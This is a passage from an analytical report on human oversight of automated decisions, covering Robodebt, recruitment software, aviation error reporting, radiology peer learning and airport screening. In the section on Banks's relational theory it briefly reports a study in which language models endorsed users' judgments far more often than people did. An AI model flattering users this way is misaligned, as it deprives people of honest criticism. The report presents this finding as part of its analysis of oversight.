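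Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the software did, and lists became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. This is a more encouraging result than the JRC's, but the two studies tested different kinds of work:

| | JRC experiment | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Visible to the overseer | Hidden, though a CV may contain hints |
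| Task | Choose one of two applicants | Contact about 23 people per vacancy |
| Alternatives to the system's advice | Only the other applicant | The whole CV database |
| Setting | One-off online session without an employer | Recruiters' ordinary work |
| Who had a system's advice | The researchers decided | The recruiter decided for each vacancy |

Hiding gender makes it harder for recruiters to act on a preference for men or women. The scope of the recruiter's task may matter as much. In the JRC's experiment, choosing a woman meant turning down the other applicant. A Jobindex recruiter can add a woman to her list without removing a man, so fairness conflicts less with her employer's interest. She can also look for good candidates whom the software has missed, whereas the JRC's professionals could only accept or reject what they saw. But the Danish results cover only the first step of hiring.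 Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired, and an employer who sees the candidates' names could still prefer the men.

Jobindex recruiters also get some of the feedback that the JRC's interviewees wanted. About 29 per cent of the people they contact, or six or seven per vacancy, reply to say whether the job interests them. A recruiter can learn from these replies whether her suggestions suit the candidates, but not whether she has overlooked qualified women.

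The main doubt about the Danish result is that recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fairness ratio is always 0.95 for nursing jobs and 0.70 for computing jobs, whether or not recruiters use the software's list. If four in five of the vacancies where they use the list are nursing jobs, and four in five of the others are computing jobs, the average ratio is 0.90 with the list and 0.75 without it. The list would look helpful although it had changed nothing. To find out whether it helps, Jobindex would have to choose at random which vacancies come with recommendations.

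## Australia's Robodebt scheme: staff warnings that did not change the decision

Unlike the professionals in the JRC's experiment, the staff and lawyers who objected to Australia's automated Robodebt scheme had superiors who were counting on the scheme to save money. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used a crude estimate of people's past income to demand that they repay welfare benefits. The scheme was unlawful, and government lawyers had advised before it began that the estimate might not comply with the law. Front-line staff, charities, tribunal members and outside lawyers later raised problems too. The government did not stop relying solely on the estimate until November 2019, when it was about to settle a Federal Court case.

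### How averaging turned honest declarations into debts

In Australia, the benefit a person can receive depends on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records give only the total that an employer paid her over a period, often the whole financial year. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

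Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefits from January to June. Her employer reports that she worked the whole financial year.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she declared | Nothing (not on benefit) | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The system therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With A$1,000 of income she would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for July to December,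 but this does not help her because she claimed no benefit then.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same wage in every fortnight of the period, but few of the people Human Services was checking did. The department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated manually, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released. Human Services had this result before Cabinet approved the scheme. The summary does not give the size of the differences.

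### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. When it found a mismatch, a compliance officer would investigate. Under Robodebt, the mismatch could be enough to create a debt.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for large mismatches and a strong likelihood of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, with later years added |
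| First step | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | A letter told the recipient to explain the mismatch online |
| Pay details | The officer could require them from the employer | The recipient had to find them |
| Averaging | Rare, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient supplied nothing the department accepted |

In the hypothetical housing claim, a caseworker could have corrected the error by telephoning the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to make that call themselves, sometimes five years after the event. Some employers had closed, and the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to reply online.

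In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The others might have moved house, missed the letter or not understood it, but the system averaged their income anyway. Some who replied confirmed that the annual total was correct but had not been warned that the system would then spread it across the year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

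### Did employees review the notices?

The EDPS presents Robodebt as a case of overseers with the wrong intentions. It says employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices and could in theory override them, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

The Royal Commission's overview contradicts the EDPS's description on the central point. Human Services expected most cases to run entirely online, and it aimed to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it. Under the online system, no one reviewed a typical debt, so a reviewer's intentions could not have affected it. The EDPS's description is closer to the manual version of 2015, when officers did handle cases. But they too relied on the tax figures to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply, so a more careful officer following the same procedure would have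 reached the same result.

It is also doubtful that employees could always override the system. An inquiry report quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2022) describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery was supposed to stop while a tribunal reviewed her case. Services Australia (formerly Human Services) confirmed that this was noted on her record. The report cites her case as an example of employees being unable to override automated processes, though a single case cannot show how common this was.

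The EDPS is right that pressure for volume mattered, and in Robodebt it shaped the scheme's design long before any employee could have hurried through a notice. By 2014 the branch of Human Services that devised the scheme was under growing pressure to carry out more compliance checks. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the first 866,857 cases. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week.

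### Legal advice that did not reach Cabinet

Human Services paid benefits, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 Social Services' in-house lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff agreed. In January 2015 an official, Whitecross, strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, against the proposal. The Royal Commission thought it more likely than not that Wilson passed the department's concerns to its head, Finn Pratt.

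Up to this point the warning had moved up the hierarchy, and Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there who was heavily involved in developing the proposal, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The officials involved later accepted that their reply gave no sensible answer to the legal advice.

Withnell also removed mention of averaging and the need for new legislation from a draft brief to ministers. Social Services objected again. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an official named Kimber wrote in a draft email later in January that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but editing toned this down. The final brief said that the law would have to change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott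 Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February 2015 and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

Within two weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The number of planned reviews had not changed, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer relied on averaging.

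An honest proposal would have had to ask parliament to change the rules retrospectively for benefits already received. The Royal Commission thought this would have met strong opposition. Leaving averaging out of the document avoided that debate and denied ministers who had not worked on the proposal the information they needed to object.

### Front-line staff and public complaints

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk about the debts that averaging would create. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission concluded that she was "absolutely correct" and that "the shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to". The Canberra Times reports that she was one of several public servants who told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Her supervisor and the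 help desk could advise her on how to apply the process, but they probably had no power to suspend it.

In anonymous submissions to the Royal Commission, other employees said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). Nobody could question these witnesses in public, and some may have become more certain of the illegality after the courts had dealt with it. But they still feared repercussions more than three years after the government abandoned averaging, which suggests that many would have hesitated to object at the time.

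In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services about wrong debts, unfair penalties and the difficulty of finding old pay records. Newspapers were reporting on people who first heard of a debt from a collection agency, and on a young man's suicide. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix some of its faults, but kept using income averaging to calculate debts. Ministers publicly attacked critics and maintained that the system had not changed.

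The Royal Commission found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. By then, the complaints had shown what the lawyers had predicted in 2014. The department treated the complaints mainly as evidence of a poor website and confusing letters, which it could repair without giving up the savings.

### The Ombudsman, the tribunal and the courts

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began his own inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who said that Human Services could use averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission concluded in a confidential chapter that pressure on the lawyer had influenced this opinion, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on a later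 investigation into six people involved.

When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation. They said Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the tax figures, but the plan had always allowed this. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services had contributed a good deal to his report, and ministers used it to answer every critic. He asked about the scheme's legality again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave the issue out of his next report.

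Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove that a person had been overpaid. Human Services obeyed each order and looked for other evidence in that case, but it kept using averaging in all the others. Its agreements with Social Services required it to refer such decisions to that department so that the two could consider an appeal, which might have produced a ruling that was much harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn which argument had worked.

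In mid-2018 Human Services finally referred one of these decisions to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Social Services did not ask for a final version or act on the draft, and averaging continued for another fifteen months.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers told the Department of Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Rather than defend the method in court, the department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope that the case would end. It also sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled Amato's case with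 a court declaration to the same effect. Because the declaration concerned the method itself, the department could not avoid its effect by correcting one person's file.

### Savings that the budget already counted

In the 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The first 866,857 reviews had to save an average of about A$1,270 each, using hardly any staff time. Restoring an officer's check would have raised the cost and reduced the number of debts. Even without those checks, the forecast proved far too high, because debts were fewer and smaller than expected.

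Morrison had said publicly that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission found that the proposal responded precisely to his agenda and came from a public service where even senior staff were under intense pressure. Because officials felt they had to "just get it done", concerns that the plan was not ready "went either unexpressed or unheard". Unexpressed and unheard concerns need different remedies. Officials who keep quiet because they fear their superiors need protection, but protecting someone like Taylor, who had already spoken up, would not have made anyone act on what she said.

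The Australian Public Service Commission later investigated officials' conduct and found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, accounted for 12 of the breaches. One was creating a culture that stopped people from properly raising problems with the scheme, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The investigators considered the evidence independently of the Royal Commission, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* explains. Their finding therefore supports the view that staff were afraid to bring bad news, although much of their evidence was the same as the Royal Commission's.

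### When the recipient of a warning owns the decision

Most of these warnings went to people who could not accept them without admitting a mistake or giving up expected savings. Human Services received the objections to its own proposal and drafted the document that was supposed to disclose them. It also decided which of its tribunal defeats to pass on. People used these channels, but the organisation under criticism controlled what happened next.

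Critics of a decision can come to share responsibility for it, as happened at Social Services. Its officials had opposed averaging in 2015, but once Cabinet had approved the scheme as part of the Social Services budget, admitting that it was unlawful would have exposed their failure to stop it. Wilson had received unequivocal advice against the proposal and taken it to the head of her department, yet the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

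Delay also made warnings harder to accept. If the government had stopped the scheme in early 2015, it would have given up only forecast savings. In January 2017 it would have had to reopen the debts of about 99,000 people, and by 2020 it had to refund 381,000 people. Officials who were already reluctant to report the problem would have had more reason to stay silent each year.

People responsible for a decision sometimes correct it, and they often understand it best. A manager who suspended a programme after every objection could not run it. Sending a warning elsewhere does not always help either. The Ombudsman was independent, but he relied on the departments for documents and accepted their explanation. The tribunal reached the right answer, but its decision applied only to the person who had appealed. The Federal Court case succeeded because the result was public and applied to the method.

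The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would limit what the owner of a decision can do with a warning:

- Departments should attach legal advice on the need for legislation to budget proposals that they send to Cabinet.
- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, Social Services should have it finalised or record why not.
- The body that replaces the tribunal should publish important first-level decisions on social security.
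- The government should consider having a separate body audit automated decisions.

Its recommendations for front-line staff are weaker in this respect. They call for genuine consultation on new programmes and for "constructive processes" through which management reviews and answers feedback. These could help with faulty screens or unclear letters. But Taylor objected to the basis of the scheme, and the same management would still decide whether she was right.

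### What officials said in their defence

Jayson Ryman and a colleague named Britton, who worked on the original idea, said that the department had "always" used averaging. They also relied on a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging in some circumstances. The Royal Commission held that they had misunderstood the section, but noted that neither was a lawyer and found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the scheme would be unlawful. It could not conclude that either had intended to mislead Cabinet.

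This defence is partly right, because averaging was an old practice and not always unlawful. An officer could use it fairly if a recipient confirmed that she had earned a steady wage. But the department kept the calculation and removed the officer who checked whether it suited the person's circumstances.

Officials also called averaging a "last resort" for people who had failed to provide information. This is harder to accept, since the pilots had shown that most recipients would not respond, and by January 2017 averaging had been used in 76 per cent of the online cases.

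Morrison has always disputed the Royal Commission's findings against him. He says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) that the anti-corruption investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. The investigation did find that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. That finding does not make the scheme lawful, and the brief he signed did mention a need for legislation.

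### Refunds and findings against individuals

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action by recipients. The government then announced it would refund A$746 million, an average of almost A$2,000 a person, and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2024) values the settlement at A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, so this figure overlaps with the refunds. SBS reports that the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021.

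Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the NACC said that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated investigations could be oppressive. In October 2024 the NACC's inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had not properly withdrawn from the decision despite a conflict of interest, according to The New Daily (2024). A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains, and an investigation began in April 2025.

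The investigators reported in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not. They found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services, the department that had warned him about averaging. They referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. The scheme had taken A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, whose reaction gave Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) its title.

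The investigators made no new recommendations because the government had already reformed the budget process and its departments' dealings with the Ombudsman. The government has been slower to regulate automated decisions. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that Robodebt could happen again. A member of parliament had introduced a bill in September to require notice, explanations and a right of review, but the House of Representatives had not yet passed it. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the centre gave the example of a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct the result.

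## Aviation, hospitals and airport screening: when people are open about their errors

In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected to find fewer recorded medication errors where staff rated their nurse manager highly, but she found more. Her explanation was that people are more willing to report mistakes under a good manager. Superiors ignored the people who warned about Robodebt, but many errors never reach a superior because whoever made or noticed them keeps quiet. Hospitals and aviation regulators have worked on that problem for decades.

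### Why better-led units had more errors on record

The eight units belonged to two urban teaching hospitals. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of Edmondson's paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units identically.

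Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one clear outlier. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the stricter units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse said that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers of the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson stressed that these differences existed within the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy on errors could not explain them.

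The result held when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, which could otherwise have explained why well-led units had more errors. The way the errors came to light also supports her explanation. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If better-led staff had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. With only eight units, though, chance could account for some of the difference between the two correlations.

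Invented figures show how a count of recorded errors can mislead:

| | Closed unit | Open unit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made per thousand patient days | 30 | 25 |
| Share that comes to light | 10% | 80% |
| Errors on record | 3 | 20 |

A hospital director who saw only the last row would praise the unit that made more errors. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it concluded that the software works well in an office because that office never reports a wrong score.

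Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected, so she did not claim that open units are safer. Openness may raise the number of detected errors at first and lower it later, once staff have fixed the reported problems. Her study could not test this because it compared units with one another and did not track each one over time.

### Psychological safety in work teams

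Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, gave psychological safety its usual definition, a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Such risks include asking a question that may sound stupid, admitting a mistake and telling a senior colleague that she is wrong. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from being close-knit, because close-knit teams may suppress disagreement, and from letting members do as they please.

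She tested the idea at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, another summary, reports that 427 members of 51 teams completed a survey, and two or three managers outside each team rated how well it learned and performed. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the differences between teams in how much learning they reported, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and 35 per cent of the differences in the managers' ratings. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because people who like their team may give it high marks on every question.

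Once Edmondson had taken psychological safety into account, a team's confidence in its own ability made little difference to how well it learned. This suggests that training overseers to spot errors may achieve little if they expect trouble for mentioning them. But she surveyed one company at one point in time, so the survey cannot show whether feeling safe helped teams learn or whether teams came to feel safe because their discussions had gone well.

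People also need time to report problems, even when they feel safe doing so. Edmondson and Anita Tucker, a specialist in operations management, studied everyday failures such as missing supplies in nine hospitals with a good reputation for nursing. The nurses met nearly one such failure an hour. In 93 per cent of cases they quickly worked around it, for example by taking supplies from the next ward, and told nobody who could deal with the cause. Polish employment advisers similarly worked around a defective form when they ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person because it had no better answer. The patients and the homeless person got help, but the people responsible for the defects never heard about them.

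### Reports that the regulator never sees

Airline pilots have more reason than most overseers to hide a mistake, because the regulator can suspend their licence. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed, and the investigation found that people in American aviation had no good way to share warnings. On 30 April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme. The FAA soon decided that people would report more if another organisation received the reports. In August it made an agreement with NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

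The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant or mechanic files a report with NASA. She fills in a form describing what happened, including a strip with her name and contact details so that NASA can ask her questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes everything else in the report that could identify her or anyone she mentions. The strip is then the only proof that she filed the report. NASA sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes its findings for everyone in aviation.

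The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, for instance from a radar record, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can use the returned strip to show that she reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it. The violation must also have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

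The protection has exceptions. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. In both cases it leaves the names in and sends a copy to the FAA. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own rules on penalties.

A variation on the earlier model of the overseer's choice shows what each protection adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot has strayed from her assigned altitude by mistake. She would lose 10 if penalised and 0.5 by writing a report, and the FAA has a one in ten chance of finding out if she doesn't report it.

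| Arrangement | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator reads the report and may punish her | 1 | 10.5 |
| The report is confidential | 1 | 1.5 |
| The report is confidential and earns a waiver | 1 | 0.5 |

Confidentiality removes most of the reason to stay silent, but only the waiver makes reporting the better choice for someone who considers only her own interests. Many pilots file reports to get the waiver, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Their reports can still contain useful warnings.

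NASA (2021) lists independence among the reporting system's principles and calls it necessary for building trust. NASA cannot suspend licences and, unlike the departments that received the warnings about Robodebt, has no savings target that a report might threaten. But it cannot make the FAA act on what it learns. A benefits agency that copied the arrangement would find it harder to protect the identities of people who report errors, because removing a name helps little if only one caseworker in a small office handled the claim.

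Another drawback of removing names is that once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can tell the pilot whether she keeps making the same mistake. Overseers need that kind of personal feedback to improve, and giving it requires a record of who decided what.

### From scored peer review to peer learning

Radiologists have kept such records for years. In 2002 the American College of Radiology introduced RADPEER, a programme in which they grade one another's work. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier images too, and so forms an opinion of how a colleague interpreted them. She records that opinion as a score on a standard scale, as the College's *Understanding RADPEER* explains. The original scale had four points, and cases scored 3 or 4 went to a local committee. Hospitals use the results to show that their doctors are competent.

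A radiologist who gives a colleague's report a poor score may harm that colleague's standing, and may be graded by the same colleague next month. In one scored programme, reviewers gave a 3 or 4, the scores for more serious errors, to just 26 of 4,861 reports (0.53 per cent), whereas audits of radiologists have typically found errors in 3 to 5 per cent of their work. The comparison is rough, because an audit may count small errors that would not deserve a 3. The choice of cases may also have lowered the rate. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports that reviewers often skipped complex CT and MRI scans because these take longer. Still, reluctance to mark down a colleague probably explains part of such a large gap.

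In a 2020 survey of 742 radiologists, nearly half said they did not learn enough from peer review, according to *Pearls and Pitfalls of Peer Learning*, an article from the American Roentgen Ray Society.

Peer learning replaces the score with a discussion. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, and the group considers how the error arose and how to prevent it. Sharpe (2023), in *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement*, argues that a department cannot analyse its errors until people reveal them, which they are more likely to do if nobody is trying to assign blame. *Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) describes a programme in which radiologists met by video about every two months to discuss 5 to 15 cases.

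*Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* compares results before and after one practice made the change. Submissions rose from 3 a month to 36, and the number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to about 35. Submissions per participant rose only from 0.6 to about 1, so most of the increase came from people who had not taken part before. The practice also went from counting "discrepancies" to counting "learning opportunities", which is a broader term. The figures are good evidence that doctors prefer to share cases when no score is attached, but they do not measure how many errors the old system had hidden.

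Figures on each person's errors can also be a good way to teach. Kim Adcock, who ran radiology for the health organisation Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, used years of records to chart how many tumours each doctor had missed on mammograms. Even experts miss 10 to 15 per cent, so a doctor can learn little about her ability from one missed tumour. From the charts, she could see whether she was outside the normal range, and she could go back to the images she had misread. A hospital could also use the charts to decide whom to dismiss, and doctors who suspected this might protect their figures by calling more healthy women back for further tests.

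Hospitals and patients can also learn from peer review whether a doctor is competent, which discussion groups are not designed to show. The college has since announced a successor, RADPEER QI, that combines review and learning in one programme (American College of Radiology, *RADPEER*). Doctors may stop sharing their mistakes again if they think the same software is grading them.

### Fictional threats at airport scanners

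Peer learning and NASA's system both depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong, but an overseer may not notice even when the system she oversees has become useless. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system's help. The researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90 per cent to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only six physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

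One group had to form a view before seeing the system's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the last round, that group did worse than the group that saw the answer first, with 52 per cent correct against 65. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and real systems seldom fail so completely. Even so, psychological safety could not have led the other thirty physicians to report a fault they had not noticed.

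Airport screeners can get feedback about errors that they would otherwise never discover. A screener watching X-ray images of luggage may never see a real bomb in her career, and people who search for something very rare tend to miss it when it appears. Threat image projection software gives her practice by occasionally inserting a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. If she marks the bag as suspicious, she sees a message that the threat was fictional and checks the real contents again. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message that she missed a threat. If she marks a bag and no message appears, she has to assume that the threat is real.

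In the earlier model, the probability that the screener learns of her mistake is 1 for every inserted threat. She also learns of it within seconds, while she still remembers what she looked at, and the mistake has harmed nobody.

The airport can record every result. If most screeners miss the same type of knife, the next training session can cover it. The airport can also rank screeners by their monthly catch rate, but the ranking may largely reflect luck. Suppose two screeners would each catch 80 per cent of threats in the long run, and each sees 50 threats a month. In about one month in four, chance alone will put their scores at least 10 percentage points apart. Over a year, with 600 threats each, a gap of that size would almost certainly reflect a real difference in skill.

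Ranking also gives screeners a reason to stop more bags, because marking every doubtful image raises their catch rate. This leads to more searches and longer queues, so a fair assessment would have to include false alarms. Even then, a screener who is told she missed a threat may treat the message as a mark against her and not study the image.

A benefits agency could use the same method by adding fictional claims to a caseworker's queue, such as one that reports a month's wages twice, and telling her immediately after each decision what she missed. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion article, suggests building libraries of cases with planted errors. It also suggests using data on how often reviewers intervene to help the reviewers, not to punish them. An outside body might also plant errors to test whether an organisation complies with an oversight rule, but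 caseworkers would need to know that their practice results do not count in that test.

The agency can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of. If nobody at the agency knows that payroll records can contain duplicates, nobody will put a duplicate in the fictional claims. To learn about errors it doesn't know of, the agency has to hear from colleagues in other offices, the people who built the software and claimants.

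### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026) centres a theory of oversight on these contacts in *Humans-around-the-loop*, an essay published in June by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. She argues that research and regulation mostly treat oversight as a matter between one person and one system. Her alternative, which she calls a relational theory, draws on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through dealings with other people. If so, an overseer's ability to catch errors depends on her relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect, as well as on the skill she brings to the job.

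Banks fears that AI advice will weaken contact between colleagues. A caseworker who is unsure about a claim might once have asked a colleague, but a precise risk score or a fluent paragraph from a chatbot may make asking seem unnecessary. She adds that people may become less tolerant of criticism, citing a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49 per cent more often than other people did. Users preferred and trusted the models that agreed with them.

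Banks's argument about tolerance for criticism applies better to chatbots than to the systems in most of the earlier cases. Polish advisers, for example, received a profile that contained no flattery. Banks also presents the loss of discussion as a likely effect that no one has measured in courts or hospitals. A deployer could measure it by counting how often staff ask colleagues for a second opinion before and after a system is introduced.

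Mitchell and colleagues also think that extended use of AI harms overseers, but they focus mainly on the individual's mental skills. The two explanations point to different remedies. A caseworker who has lost practice could work on some claims without the software. If she has instead lost the habit of asking others, she needs regular meetings where the group argues over difficult claims, much as radiologists do in peer learning.

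Some overseers have asked for this contact. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and many found it frustrating to check every one. When asked what would help, they wanted a clear account of their role, insight into how the system reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. These were small workshops about designing a better screen, so they show what people wanted but not whether it would have helped them catch more errors.

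Overseers need contact with developers because each group knows things the other does not. For example, a caseworker knows that seasonal workers have irregular wages, while the developer knows that the model assumes regular ones. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work and deal with one another, instead of only interviewing individual experts, and wants professionals to help choose data and monitor the system. The EDPS's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without such contact. Boeing assumed that pilots would handle any unusual behaviour by software that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser, but they had too little information and training, and struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. By then, pilots had been able to report problems confidentially to NASA for more than forty years, but such reports cannot replace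 an explanation from the manufacturer before the first flight.

### Complaints as feedback

People affected by a decision often know facts that neither the caseworker nor the developer has, as the claimant in the hypothetical housing case knows what she earned. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, lists contestability, along with controllability and authority, as one of three tests of whether a person's involvement in a decision is real (Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*). People usually defend the right to contest a decision as a protection for the individual, but the overseer can also learn from a complaint if it reaches her and she has time to read it.

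Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly. Of the people refused, 25 complain, and 5 of those are right. If reading a complaint alongside the file takes half an hour, the office needs 12.5 hours a month to find 5 of the 100 errors. A manager who counts only closed claims will see those hours as lost. The office might save time by having a separate complaints team answer the letters, but then the caseworkers who made the mistakes would not learn from them.

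The other 95 people say nothing. Some do not know that the decision was wrong, and some lack the time or confidence to object. The office could look for these errors by choosing 20 refusals at random each month and calling the claimant or her employer. At 20 minutes a call, this would take less than seven hours and find two errors on average, with an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one in a given month. Calls would find slightly fewer errors per hour than complaints do, but they would also reach people who would never have complained.

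Complaints also give a one-sided view, because people rarely complain about receiving money they were not owed. A caseworker who hears only from people she wrongly refused may become too generous. If complaints also count against her in her appraisal, she has a reason to approve doubtful claims or to talk people out of complaining. The random check should therefore include approvals.

### Errors that nobody sees

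Pilots usually know when they have come too close to another aircraft, and everyone knows when one crashes. Pilots' errors also put their own lives at risk. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal faces no such danger and may never hear of the claimant again.

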